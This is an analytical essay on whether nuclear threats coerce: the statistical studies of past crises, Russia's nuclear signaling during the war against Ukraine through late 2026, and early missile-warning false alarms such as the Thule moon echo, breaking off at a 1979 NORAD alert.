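Leaders may also hold back from using nuclear weapons because they think it would be wrong, or because they expect others would treat them as outcasts. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald calls this the nuclear taboo. Her main evidence, in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), is that the United States did not use nuclear weapons even against enemies that could not retaliate with their own, as in Vietnam, so fear of retaliation by the victim cannot explain its restraint.

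American leaders also worried about Soviet or Chinese intervention, the reaction of allies and whether the weapons would achieve much against scattered guerrillas, and these worries could explain their restraint. A leader who expects political damage from breaking a norm may behave exactly like one who believes in it, so the motive cannot be inferred from restraint alone. The motive may not matter much for coercion, because an opponent has less reason to fear a government's nuclear threats if it believes that either morality or the risk of political damage will hold that government back.

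Governments can use the taboo itself to coerce. Perkovich describes how they invoke it to threaten a possible nuclear user with isolation, sanctions and perhaps a conventional attack. This spares them from having to threaten nuclear war themselves.

### What the statistics measure

Political scientists have studied past crises to find out whether nuclear weapons help a government get its way. In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) examined more than 200 compellent threats backed by military force between 1918 and 2001, and found that threats from nuclear-armed states were no more likely to succeed than threats from other states. Nuclear-armed states made 50 of the threats, and ten of those (20 percent) succeeded.

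*Nuclear Coercion and Nuclear Skepticism*, a chapter of Sechser and Fuhrmann's later book (2017), develops a theory that would explain this result. As Downes and Glaser summarize it, states that make compellent demands rarely have enough at stake to justify nuclear use, usually have conventional forces that could achieve their aims, and would face an enormous international backlash if they used a nuclear weapon. Sechser and Fuhrmann grant that nuclear threats could work where these obstacles are absent, but think such situations are exceedingly rare.

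Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In 52 pairings of opponents from 20 crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons, he found that the side with the larger arsenal was more likely to get what it wanted. A later book chapter, *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, puts the superior side's chance of achieving its basic goals at over ten times the inferior side's. In 2009, Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal had studied a wider set of 79 pairings from 36 crises that involved at least one nuclear-armed state. They found that nuclear weapons helped against opponents that had none, but the advantage shrank or disappeared when both sides had them.

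Kroenig's explanation fits the island example. If a larger arsenal cut the first government's expected loss from 100 points to 50, it could tolerate a 10 percent risk instead of 5 and match its rival. But if the other side can still destroy the country, a larger arsenal might cut the loss only to 95, which would raise the tolerable risk to about 5.3 percent. The explanation is therefore most plausible where one side could limit the damage to itself, and least plausible between states with large forces that can survive an attack.

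The statistical result is also fragile. Higgins's *Survivability Not Superiority* reanalyzed Kroenig's data and found that the link between superiority and victory did not hold under other reasonable ways of coding and modeling the cases, and that the original study substantially understated the uncertainty. That is not surprising, because the 52 pairings come from only 20 crises, and pairings from the same crisis are not independent evidence.

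The studies also measure different things. Kroenig, like Beardsley and Asal, asks who won a crisis, and a crisis may involve only deterrence. Sechser and Fuhrmann ask whether the target complied with a demand. Downes and Glaser's count shows that none of the three datasets consists mainly of nuclear threats.

| Study | Cases | Share containing a compellent nuclear threat |
|---|---|---|
| Beardsley and Asal | 79 pairings with at least one nuclear-armed state | 6% |
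| Kroenig | 52 pairings with nuclear weapons on both sides | 17% |
| Sechser and Fuhrmann | 50 compellent threats by nuclear-armed states | 12% |

Kroenig, and Beardsley and Asal, defend their approach by arguing that a nuclear arsenal affects every crisis its owner enters, whether or not anyone mentions it. Sechser and Fuhrmann reject that assumption, but say that a fair test of it has to include every compellent threat by a nuclear-armed state. Sechser and Fuhrmann's result is therefore good evidence that merely owning nuclear weapons does not make a state's demands succeed, but weaker evidence about what happens when a leader actually threatens to use them.

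### Ten threats

Downes and Glaser looked for cases in which a nuclear-armed state demanded a change and backed the demand with an open or implied nuclear threat. They found ten since 1945 and judged that three had plausibly succeeded.

| Year | Threatening state | Target | Demand | Judged a success? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | United States | Japan | Surrender | Yes |
| 1956 | Soviet Union | Britain, France | Leave the Suez Canal area | No |
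| 1958 | Soviet Union | United States, Britain, France | Leave West Berlin | No |
| 1961 | Soviet Union | United States, Britain, France | Leave West Berlin | No |
| 1962 | United States | Soviet Union | Remove missiles from Cuba | Yes |
| 1969 (June) | Soviet Union | China | Return to border talks | No |
| 1969 (August) | Soviet Union | China | Return to border talks | Yes |
| 1969 (October) | United States | Soviet Union, North Vietnam | End the Vietnam War | No |
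| 1973 | United States | Egypt | Withdraw a request for American and Soviet troops | No |
| 2001–02 | India | Pakistan | Stop supporting cross-border terrorism | No |

The 30 percent success rate is based on only ten threats. Even if they were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 7 and 65 percent. The credibility problem also arises fully only when the target can retaliate with nuclear weapons. Japan had none, and the United States had just destroyed Hiroshima. Counting only threats against targets that could retaliate with nuclear weapons leaves eight threats, two of which succeeded.

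Both successes need qualification. In 1962 the United States raised its nuclear alert level, and the Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba. But Washington also had stronger conventional forces in the Caribbean, and it secretly agreed to remove its own missiles from Turkey. In 1969 Moscow asked other governments how they would react to a strike on China's nuclear sites, and China returned to the talks. Perkovich cites a study of the conflict that found no evidence that Moscow seriously considered such a strike. The threat may have worked even though it was a bluff, but it gained only negotiations. Some Chinese leaders were so alarmed that they suspected the Soviet peace gesture was cover for a surprise invasion.

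Individual coding judgments can change the totals. Britain and France withdrew from Suez in 1956, so Sechser and Fuhrmann count that demand as successful in their dataset. Downes and Glaser call the nuclear threat a failure because the two countries very likely withdrew for other reasons. Counting that one case as a success would raise the success rate from 30 to 40 percent. The number of threats also depends on the definition. McGeorge Bundy, a former US national security adviser, wrote that the United States made none between 1962 and 1984, while the political scientist Richard Betts used a looser definition and found American threats, including ones in 1973 and 1980. A sensible point in a Stimson Center commentary on the dispute is that conclusions about nuclear leverage depend on a few dangerous crises, and that Congo and Angola are not among them.

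### The cases nobody sees

Governments choose which crises to enter, and this distorts the historical record. If both claimants to the island knew that it was worth 5 points to one and 10 to the other, the one that valued it at 5 would give way before a crisis began. The crises that happen tend to involve opponents who are closely matched or who have misjudged each other. Historians will therefore see many stalemates and failed threats even if nuclear weapons strongly influence which disputes turn into crises. Downes and Glaser expect the nuclear balance to predict the outcome mainly when the threat is a surprise, because the target did not account for the threat when it entered the conflict.

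A successful implicit threat may leave no trace. A weak state might drop a claim because it fears a nuclear-armed neighbor, even if neither government mentions nuclear weapons. Sechser and Fuhrmann's data would not include that success because there was no demand, and Kroenig's would not include it because there was no crisis. Governments may also avoid making threats that they expect to fail, which would create the opposite bias by making the threats they do make look more effective than nuclear threats in general.

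Downes and Glaser doubt that they have missed many silent successes, in which a target concedes before any threat is made. They argue that a target would usually do better to wait for the threat, since it could still give in afterward, and that historians would notice a concession large enough to justify a nuclear threat. Their argument is more persuasive for concessions of territory than for policies that a government quietly never adopts. Other scholars have suggested that China's first nuclear test in 1964 helped persuade the United States to recognize the People's Republic, but Washington also wanted to isolate the Soviet Union, and the historical record does not show how much each motive mattered.

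## Russia's nuclear threats in the war against Ukraine

Russia made its nuclear threats over Ukraine in public and linked them to demands, so anyone can check what it got, whereas historians may never learn of threats that succeeded in secret. It is harder to tell why Russia got what it did, because a Western government that held back usually had several reasons, and fear of nuclear war was only one of them.

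### The alert order of February 2022

Vladimir Putin announced the invasion on 24 February 2022, soon after a large nuclear exercise. He warned outsiders who might interfere of consequences they had never seen in their "entire history." The French foreign minister, Jean-Yves Le Drian, replied that Putin should remember that NATO is a nuclear alliance too. Three days later Putin ordered Russia's deterrence forces onto "high combat alert," citing Western sanctions and aggressive statements by NATO officials.

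The order sounded more drastic than the changes that followed. According to *The Long Shadow*, a study of the first 18 months of the war by the Washington think tank CSIS, Defense Minister Sergei Shoigu reported that the command posts of the strategic nuclear forces had more staff. American officials said that they did not fully understand the announcement and saw no "muscle movements" in the forces. When a reporter asked Joe Biden whether Americans should worry about a nuclear war, he said no.

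To ease tensions, Washington postponed a test of its silo-based intercontinental missile, the Minuteman III, and canceled the test a month later. Russia largely ignored this and tested its own new intercontinental missile, the Sarmat, on 20 April. In March, by contrast, French President Emmanuel Macron sent two more missile submarines to sea, so that three of the country's four were out at once. Perkovich calls this move unprecedented and says Macron did not announce it but meant Russian officials to detect it.

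### The autumn of 2022

In September 2022 Ukrainian forces broke through Russian lines in the Kharkiv region while others advanced toward the city of Kherson in the south. On 21 September Putin called up reservists and declared that Russia would defend its territorial integrity with "all weapon systems available to us," adding that this was not a bluff. Nine days later he announced the annexation of four Ukrainian regions, parts of which Ukraine still held. The foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, had already said that Russia's laws and doctrines would apply to all of its territory, including any that it added later. Taken literally, these statements meant that a Ukrainian advance on Kherson was now an attack on Russian territory.

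American intelligence agencies were also intercepting Russian military communications. Perkovich, citing Bob Woodward's book *War* (2024), reports that they told Biden there was up to a 50 percent chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons against Ukrainian targets if its lines failed dramatically and its control of Crimea was in doubt. That estimate applied only if such a collapse occurred. If the chance of a collapse was one in five (an invented figure), the chance of a collapse leading to nuclear use was at most 10 percent, which is still appallingly high.

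Later accounts support the view that the danger was real. In November 2022 the *New York Times* reported that Russian military leaders had discussed in October when they might use a nuclear weapon, though Putin had not taken part. CIA director William Burns said in September 2024 that there had been a genuine risk of Russia using shorter-range nuclear weapons in the autumn of 2022. Perkovich has heard vague references to activity that might have been preparation of such weapons. The United States has never published the details, so outsiders have to take the estimate largely on trust.

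On 23 October 2022, Shoigu and the chief of the General Staff began calling Western counterparts to claim that Ukraine was preparing a "dirty bomb," a conventional explosive that scatters radioactive material. Western officials feared that Moscow was inventing a pretext to use a nuclear weapon.

Western leaders warned publicly of severe consequences and, according to CSIS, privately threatened to retaliate with conventional weapons. American officials never said that "all options are on the table," the customary hint at nuclear weapons. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, kept in contact with two of Putin's senior aides, according to the Czech news site Novinky's *Analytici*. India's defense minister, Rajnath Singh, told Shoigu on 26 October that using nuclear weapons would violate the basic tenets of humanity. In November the leaders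 of the G20, which includes Russia, India and China, declared the use or threat of nuclear weapons "inadmissible."

The dirty-bomb claims ended shortly after Singh's call, and on 27 October Putin denied that Russia had any need to use nuclear weapons. American or Indian warnings may have deterred Moscow, or it may have found a less dangerous way to avoid the collapse that American analysts had worried about. In November Russian commanders withdrew their troops from Kherson across the Dnipro river before Ukraine could trap them, and newly mobilized reservists steadied the rest of the front. The public evidence fits both explanations.

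### A new doctrine and a new missile

Russia's nuclear doctrine is the published statement of when its president may use nuclear weapons. The 2020 version gave four circumstances, which CSIS summarizes as:

- reliable data about a ballistic missile launch against Russia or its allies
- the use of nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction against them
- an attack on Russian nuclear command, control and communications
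- conventional aggression that threatens "the very existence" of the Russian state

Putin approved a new version of Russia's nuclear doctrine on 19 November 2024. According to Fakti.bg's *Medvedev threatens nuclear weapons again*, Russia may now also consider using nuclear weapons in response to a conventional attack that threatens the territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus, or when it learns that large numbers of weapons such as cruise missiles and drones are crossing its border.

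On paper this is a much lower bar, because a state can lose a province and go on existing. Ukrainian troops had held part of Russia's Kursk region since August 2024, so Russia could have claimed that the new condition was met on the day Putin signed the doctrine, but it did not launch a nuclear strike. The doctrine permits the president to use nuclear weapons without requiring him to, so an opponent who reads it closely still cannot work out what would trigger a strike.

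The timing was pointed because Biden had days earlier allowed Ukraine to fire ATACMS, an American ballistic missile with a range of up to 300 kilometers, at targets inside Russia, and Ukraine first did so on the day Putin signed. On 21 November Russia hit the Ukrainian city of Dnipro with a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik. It released several warheads, a design developed for nuclear missiles, but these carried no nuclear charge. Russia took some care to keep the launch from being mistaken for a nuclear attack, giving Washington brief notice through a channel meant for reducing nuclear risks.

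Putin then threatened to attack countries that helped Ukraine strike deep into Russia, and he linked the missile to Russia's nuclear capabilities. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American think tank, called this a marked intensification but judged from the speech that Moscow's saber-rattling was largely rhetorical, according to Kyiv Post's *Key Takeaways from the ISW*.

### Dead Hand and two submarines

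Dmitry Medvedev, president of Russia from 2008 to 2012 and now deputy chairman of its Security Council, has made many of the war's most lurid threats. In July 2025, when Donald Trump was threatening new sanctions unless Russia stopped fighting, Medvedev replied that every ultimatum was a step toward war with the United States. He also invoked the Soviet-built backup launch system Perimeter by its nickname, "Dead Hand."

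On 1 August Trump announced that he had ordered two nuclear submarines into "appropriate regions" in case Medvedev's statements were more than words. Главред's *Путін використовує Медведєва для ядерного залякування Заходу*, a Ukrainian news report, describes the exchange. Trump did not say whether the submarines carried nuclear weapons or were only nuclear-powered. The order made little military difference, because American missile submarines can reach Russia from their ordinary patrol areas.

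Medvedev continued to make nuclear threats. Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that opinions in Moscow might differ but that Putin's was the one that counted, according to ForUA's *Ядерний брязкіт*. A Russian ambassador had earlier told the BBC that Medvedev spoke as a private person, HotNews.ro's *„Nu suntem nebuni”. Medvedev, schimbare radicală de retorică* reports. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW) doubted that he spoke only for himself, since Putin could easily have silenced him. The arrangement is convenient for the Kremlin because Putin can let a threat stand if it frightens someone and attribute it to Medvedev alone if it causes trouble.

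Trump's answer was the more unusual part of the episode, because Biden's officials had refused for years to reply to nuclear talk in kind. Trump said publicly that he had moved part of the US nuclear fleet in response to a social media post by a man who has no authority to order a launch.

### The exercises of May 2026

Russia held its Victory Day parade in Moscow on 9 May 2026 without military vehicles, for fear of Ukrainian drones. On 12 May it tested a Sarmat missile. On 17 May hundreds of Ukrainian drones got through the air defenses around Moscow, and two days later Russia began a sudden three-day nuclear exercise. Russia said 64,000 soldiers took part, with 200 missile launchers, 140 aircraft, 73 surface ships and 13 submarines. On 24 May Russia struck Kyiv and the surrounding region with a large number of nuclear-capable missiles carrying conventional warheads.

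In *Russia's Nuclear Signaling in 2026 and Implications for European Security*, Matlé and Rácz (2026) interpret the sequence as a series of signals sent in response to setbacks. CSIS had found the same pattern in the first 18 months of the war. Matlé and Rácz acknowledge that preparations for the Sarmat test were visible in March and that Russia postponed the launch at least twice, so the parade did not cause the test. But the Kremlin did choose to publicize it, including with a transcript of Putin congratulating the commander of the missile forces and praising Russia's nuclear weapons as superior to the West's.

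The correlation is also weaker than it looks, because Ukraine now embarrasses Russia so often that almost any exercise would follow some setback within a few days. Still, an exercise announced two days after an attack on the capital is hard to explain by the schedule alone. Matlé and Rácz thought it unlikely that the drill was a cover for nuclear use, partly because Russia had not pulled its troops back from the front, as it would have needed to before using a nuclear weapon there.

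On 31 May Medvedev threatened attacks on nuclear power plants in Ukraine and NATO countries, after Russia had accused Ukraine of a drone attack on the Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia plant (24 Канал, *Медведєв знову погрожує ядерним ударом*, 2026).

### Medvedev's article of 23 November 2026

Medvedev made his next major threat in "State Sovereignty and Nuclear Weapons," published in the *Moscow Journal of International Law* four days after Putin had joined Trump and Xi Jinping in reaffirming that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Medvedev argued that Russia had the right, and sometimes the duty, to use nuclear weapons. According to NDTV Profit's *Russia's Nuclear Warning* (2026), he gave two situations in which Russia might consider a preemptive strike: massive conventional attacks that cause a catastrophe, and a secret Western delivery of nuclear weapons to Ukraine.

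Medvedev's legal argument is poor. Freedom Bunker's *Not Only Entitled But Also Obligated* (2026) quotes long passages of it that the state news agency TASS released. He relies on a 1996 advisory opinion in which the International Court of Justice found that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would generally violate humanitarian law, but that it could not say whether this held in an extreme case of self-defense, with a state's survival at stake. He concludes that such use would not be a crime, but the court did not find that it would be lawful. He is also inconsistent about Russia's doctrine, saying both that it "effectively" provides for a preemptive strike and that it does not "directly" provide for one. One of his grounds for preemption is that Russia has already suffered unacceptable damage, but in that case the strike would be retaliation.

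In the *Newsweek* report *Putin ally warns NATO has crossed Russia's nuclear strike red line*, Sanders (2026) wrote that Medvedev had declared that the threshold for a preemptive strike had been crossed. Medvedev's actual claim was weaker, and the headline made the danger seem much closer than he did. He wrote that Ukraine and NATO had "already created situations" in which Russia considers the possibility, that Putin weighs whether a response would be proportionate, and that events had so far not created an immediate need for one.

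ISW thought the article was part of a coordinated Kremlin effort to frighten the West into restraining Ukraine's drone and missile strikes on Russia, according to LB.ua's *ІSW* (2026). It added that years of such strikes had not made Russian nuclear use more likely. ISW's explanation of the article's purpose is persuasive, because Medvedev has talked like this for years and kept his job, though ISW infers the coordination from the Kremlin's control of its officials. Its claim about likelihood is less secure, because nobody can observe a likelihood. If the strikes had raised the chance of nuclear use from one in a thousand to one in a hundred, Russia would most probably still not have used nuclear weapons.

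### Counting the threats

Since everyone can read these statements, it might seem easy to say how many nuclear threats Russia has made. The counts differ enormously.

| Source of the count | Period | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | First 18 months of the war | Public statements, policy announcements and military developments | Nearly 450 |
| Voice of America | February 2022 to December 2024 | "Nuclear threats" | 135 |
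| LB.ua | First year of the war | Nuclear threats by Medvedev alone | 57 |
| Perkovich | February 2022 to end of 2024 | Serious threats of nuclear use | 1 |

CSIS was compiling a database of everything relevant, so its figure was not meant as a count of threats. The gap between 135 and 1, however, reflects a disagreement over what to call a threat. Perkovich, who reports the Voice of America's count to dispute it, distinguishes four things that journalists tend to lump together. An allusion mentions nuclear weapons and the damage they do, without any specific or imminent threat to use them. A gesture is a move involving nuclear forces that is meant to be noticed. A preparation is a step toward use. An expressed threat is an official statement, backed by gestures or preparations, that nuclear weapons may soon be used unless the opponent does or refrains from doing something.

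He then asks four questions about any statement: whether it comes from the leader who can order a launch, whether it contains a clear demand, whether the country's losses meet its own stated criteria for nuclear use, and whether the leader needs to act at once. For actions, he asks whether they are secret, hard to detect and rare, whether they involve nuclear weapons themselves, and whether they make more sense as preparation for an attack than as protection of the forces. A series of clear yes answers means grave danger, though he expects most real answers to fall between yes and no.

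By this test, Putin's alert order of February 2022 was an allusion accompanied by a gesture. Medvedev's article of November 2026 meets the test even less well, because Medvedev cannot order a launch, made no precise demand apart from the warning about nuclear deliveries, and wrote that there was no immediate need to act. Perkovich considers only the period of September and October 2022 urgent.

That single case does not quite fit his scheme. Putin's speech of 21 September only implied a demand, and the evidence of preparations is secret. Someone using only public sources might have coded the speech as one more allusion and so missed the most dangerous weeks of the war. Perkovich is surely right that there were not 135 serious threats, but a method that depends on intercepted messages is of limited use to newspaper readers or to the governments of small countries without their own satellites.

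A longer chronology by the German research institute SWP and the Peace Research Center Prague covers autumn 2021 to January 2025. Peace Research Center Prague's *Our work has been featured in Ukraine* summarizes the chronology's main finding that Russia mostly tried to make escalation seem more likely and seldom made explicit coercive threats. This is close to Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance, except that Russia mostly talked about the risk and did little to raise it. Allusions to escalation can still coerce, for example if one leads a chancellor to delay a shipment of tanks.

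### No direct NATO intervention

Putin's clearest demand, made on the first day of the war, was that outsiders stay out. No NATO government openly sent troops to fight, and in March 2022 the alliance refused Ukraine's request to close its airspace to Russian aircraft.

However, Biden had ruled out sending American troops in December 2021, more than two months before Putin's warning. CSIS therefore raises the possibility that NATO was never deterred, since it never intended to fight. I think the order of events shows only that the speeches of 2022 did not produce the decision. Russia's arsenal probably did play a large part in it. Western leaders said repeatedly that they would not risk a war between nuclear powers, and they would have known about Russia's missiles even if Putin had kept silent. They had other reasons too, such as publics that did not want another war and a treaty that does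 not oblige NATO to defend a non-member.

Deterrence also restrained Russia. During the Biden years, Russia did not openly attack the depots in Poland that Western weapons passed through, although those weapons were killing its soldiers.

The demand still stands. In November 2026 Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law and former adviser, said that Washington would consider guarantees for Ukraine similar to NATO's promise of mutual defense. Russian officials have consistently rejected such guarantees and any foreign troops in Ukraine after a settlement, according to Critical Threats' *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 23, 2026* (2026).

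### Fewer and slower arms

Russia wanted the West to stop arming Ukraine, but it only delayed the deliveries. Western governments sent more weapons, and more powerful ones, as the war went on, usually after months of argument.

Some direct evidence suggests that fear of nuclear war contributed to delays in Western arms deliveries to Ukraine. In April 2022 the German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, cited the risk of nuclear war to explain why Germany was not sending tanks. He agreed to send them in January 2023. In September 2022 Moscow declared that supplying Ukraine with longer-range American missiles would cross a "red line," and Washington sent the first ATACMS missiles about thirteen months later.

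Neither delay can be attributed to the threats alone. Scholz did not want Germany to act alone and approved the tanks when the United States promised some of its own. The Pentagon worried about its limited stock of ATACMS, and crews need time to learn to use any complicated weapon. A dispute in Congress that had little to do with Russia's nuclear weapons caused the longest interruption in American aid, from late 2023 to April 2024. Politicians who oppose a policy because of its cost may also cite the risk of nuclear war because it seems a more respectable reason.

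The threats probably slowed the supply of some weapons but are unlikely to explain most of the delay. The added delay was still of some use to Russia, whose army spent the winter of 2022–23 building the minefields and trenches that stopped Ukraine's offensive the following summer.

### No long-range strikes on Russia

For more than two years, Moscow's most successful demand seemed to be that Ukraine not fire American weapons into Russia. The United States made this a condition of supplying them. Biden relaxed the rule in May 2024 for targets near Kharkiv, and in November he allowed ATACMS strikes inside Russia. Within days, Russia adopted a new nuclear doctrine and fired an Oreshnik missile at Ukraine, but the strikes continued.

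Of the four demands, I would give the threats the most credit on this one, because the restriction concerned how Ukraine used weapons it already had. Shortages and training cannot explain a rule against firing missiles across the border. The administration said it was worried about escalation, which covered more than nuclear war. American officials also feared Russian sabotage in Europe or Russian help for America's enemies elsewhere, and some doubted that strikes with a small number of missiles would achieve enough to justify any risk.

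By 2026 the demand had plainly failed, and Medvedev's article was an attempt to win back through fear what Russia had already lost. Ukraine builds its own long-range drones and needs nobody's permission to fire them. According to Interfax-Ukraine's *Ані російські, ані українські сили не просунулися на фронті 28 листопада* (2026), Ukraine hit an oil refinery in the Rostov region and a pumping station in the Samara region in late November, and had recently used HIMARS, an American rocket launcher, against a command post in the Kursk region.

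### Ukrainian surrender

Russia's nuclear threats did not make Ukraine give up. Novinky reports that the Institute for the Study of War (ISW) had already concluded in November 2022 that the threats had failed to weaken Ukrainians' will to resist. Ukrainian troops entered Kherson that month, although Putin had declared the city part of Russia, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons.

Four years later Russia was still trying to win by conventional means. ISW estimated that the Russian army gained a net 20 square kilometers in November 2026, while the Ukrainian General Staff claimed to have killed or badly wounded 68,104 Russian soldiers that month. OBOZ.UA's *У листопаді армія Путіна зазнала рекордних втрат* (2026) reports both figures, the second of which comes from a party to the war.

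Russia's threats failed partly because Ukraine was being asked to give up its independence and so had more at stake than Russia did. Many Ukrainians already expected mass killing under occupation, so a nuclear threat added less. Nuclear weapons were also poorly suited to coercing Ukraine. Ukrainian troops are spread along a front of more than a thousand kilometers, and a few explosions would not have broken it. Destroying a city might have frightened the government more, but it would have brought Western retaliation and probably lost Russia the support of China and India.

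### Radars and bombers

Ukraine has at least twice struck systems that also serve Russia's nuclear forces, which is one of the ways inadvertent escalation could begin.

In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged a radar station at Armavir in southern Russia, and another drone targeted a station near Orsk, close to Kazakhstan. Both stations belong to the network that warns Moscow of ballistic missiles. Ukrainian officials argued that Russia used them to watch Ukrainian missiles and drones. American officials told the *Washington Post* that they had raised concerns with Kyiv, because Russia might think its ability to detect an American attack was under threat.

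On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases with drones smuggled close to them in trucks. It claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, but American officials estimated that it had hit about 20 and destroyed half of those. *Nuclear risk during the Russo-Ukrainian war (2022–present)* notes that the target was Russia's strategic bomber force, which was also carrying out conventional attacks on Ukraine. Ukraine had an obvious reason to destroy aircraft that were firing missiles at its cities.

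The bomber raid was far larger and did far more damage, but I think the radar strikes were more dangerous. CSIS put Russia's strategic arsenal in 2023 at 1,197 warheads on intercontinental missiles, 896 on submarine missiles and 580 for bombers. Even if Ukraine had destroyed every bomber, Russia would have kept the means to deliver 2,093 warheads, nearly four-fifths of the total. No Russian leader could have concluded from the bomber raid that the country was about to lose its ability to retaliate.

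The people who decide whether Russia is under attack depend on early-warning radars. Russia has fewer warning satellites than the United States, so it has less to check a doubtful signal against. A gap in radar coverage to the south matters little in normal times, but in a crisis with the United States it might leave a Russian commander with one ambiguous reading and ten minutes to decide whether it shows an attack.

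When the drones hit Armavir, Russia's 2020 doctrine was in force, and it listed an attack on nuclear command and control as one of four grounds for nuclear use. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons then, or after the raid on its bombers. The Russian government evidently understood that Ukraine was behind both attacks and that no American first strike was coming. That is reassuring about Russian judgment in this war, but it is weaker evidence of what would happen if the same radar stopped working during a war between Russia and the United States.

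### What the calm since 2022 shows

In *The Curtain Falls on Putin's Nuclear Theater*, Desyatnikov (2026) argues that nuclear threats constrained military aid under Biden and then lost their force, because they failed to intimidate Trump and the world could see that they were hollow. He dates the failure to late October 2025, when Putin announced tests of a nuclear-powered cruise missile and torpedo and Trump responded by calling for American nuclear tests.

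The first half of this claim is partly right, for the reasons already given. The second half has better evidence than is usual in this field, since some of it comes from Russians. HotNews.ro cites officials who told the *Washington Post* in September 2024 that people had grown used to the threats, which no longer frightened anyone. But Trump is a poor test case. In October 2025 he declined to give Ukraine Tomahawk cruise missiles, which Putin had warned against. He said that the United States needed them itself. That may have been his real reason, but he had also spoken to Putin the day before.

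Others think the calm since 2022 is misleading. Modern Diplomacy's *Do not Forget that the War in Ukraine is under Overlapping Nuclear* (2026), an opinion article, took Putin's quiet at the time as a sign that Western support for Kyiv no longer alarmed him, and expected the threats to return if the war turned against him. Russia did resume its signaling in May, after the drones reached Moscow. In *Russia Transitions to Nuclear Intimidation*, Sivitsky and Taranov (2025) argue that Russia has moved from defensive deterrence toward plans for limited or demonstrative strikes on important facilities, meant to make the West fear a larger war. We cannot tell from such plans whether Putin would carry one out, but they make it harder to dismiss all of Russia's threats as show.

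I find the warning about misreading the calm more convincing than the claim that the threats have been exposed as hollow, at least for the worst case. The American estimate of 2022 was about a routed Russian army and a threat to Crimea, and neither has happened since. Drones over Moscow and a parade without tanks have humiliated Russia, but its front was almost static in November 2026. Four years without nuclear use are decent evidence that Putin will not use nuclear weapons over an ATACMS strike or a burning refinery, but very little evidence about what he would do if his army collapsed. The last time it came close to that was the withdrawal from Kherson, and even there the army escaped.

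### Yielding and caution

The argument against giving in to Russia's nuclear threats is that blackmail will keep working as long as other countries yield to it. Andriy Yermak, then head of the Ukrainian president's office, made this argument in *The Atlantic* in September 2022, at the height of the danger. Lloyd Austin, the American defense secretary, said in December 2023 that if the West did not stand up to the Kremlin, "we will only invite more aggression, more bloodshed and more chaos." If Russia's threats succeeded, the governments of China or North Korea might conclude that a nuclear arsenal lets a country seize land and warn others not to intervene, and governments without nuclear weapons might conclude that they need them.

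The strength of this argument depends on whether other leaders draw such lessons. They might just as easily notice that Russia made threats for years, failed to conquer Ukraine and lost a great many soldiers. And if Western restraint came mostly from shortages and domestic politics, a careful observer in Beijing should not attribute it mainly to nuclear threats.

The case for caution is that wrongly dismissing a nuclear warning could be far worse than needlessly withholding a weapon. A government that holds back a missile can send it a month later, although Ukrainians will have died in the meantime, but a government that wrongly dismisses a warning may not survive to correct its mistake. This was a powerful argument in the autumn of 2022, because the agencies with the best information thought nuclear use was a real possibility. It is a much weaker reason to delay tanks when no one can see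 any preparations for nuclear use.

Critics of Biden argue that the West could have moved faster, because Ukraine crossed one red line after another and Russia did not carry out its nuclear threats. They may be right, but Western governments crossed the lines slowly, one weapon at a time, and Moscow had months to get used to each. The slowness may have been unnecessary, or it may have been the reason Russia did not act on its threats. Since nobody tried sending everything at once, neither Biden's critics nor his defenders can prove their case from the record.

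The two arguments conflict less than their advocates suggest. In October 2022 the United States continued to arm Ukraine and privately warned Moscow of the consequences of using nuclear weapons, but it kept its own troops out of the war and made no nuclear threats in return. Ukraine retook Kherson within weeks.

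## False alarms and the yearly risk of nuclear war

Part of the argument that the whole world is a hostage is that some chance of nuclear use remains as long as a deterrent stays ready. Leaders might use the weapons by choice, through blunders in a crisis, or because their equipment falsely reports an attack. The records of such false alarms are unusually detailed.

Around 1980, American duty officers held a telephone conference whenever a sensor picked up something that might threaten North America. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted 147 of these conferences between January 1979 and June 1980, or one every three or four days. Another 3,703 conferences were routine. Officers went on to a threat assessment conference, which brings in more senior people, only four times. Three of the four were false alarms,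 and the other followed a real Soviet training launch. Nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference, which includes the president.

### The moon over Greenland

The United States put its first radar for detecting intercontinental missiles at Thule in Greenland. The radar began initial operation on 1 October 1960, according to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official military history. Four days later it detected echoes from the moon. A radar calculates an object's distance from the time its echo takes to return. The moon's echo takes about two and a half seconds, long enough that it can look like a quick echo of a later pulse, which makes the moon seem much closer than it is.

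Wright (2015) writes in *The Moon and Nuclear War* that the signals indicated a massive Soviet attack with 99.9 percent certainty. *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*, a popular retelling from Today I Found Out, says the officer in charge at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defense command, called off the alert when he learned that Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was in New York.

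The official account is less dramatic. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a declassified study for the Pentagon by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, reports that the system predicted no impact points, and that both NORAD and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, treated the alarm as false. Someone may well have asked about Khrushchev too, but the lack of predicted impact points was a better reason to doubt the alarm than his travel plans.

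Thule also lacked a tracking radar, which would have helped reduce false alarms. Ray writes that a spending limit delayed the radar's completion until July 1961. The original requirement was to reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric effects, but in Ray's summary it did not mention the moon. Engineers later added a filter for it.

### Two faults at NORAD

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a mass missile attack. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, but the president was not on board.

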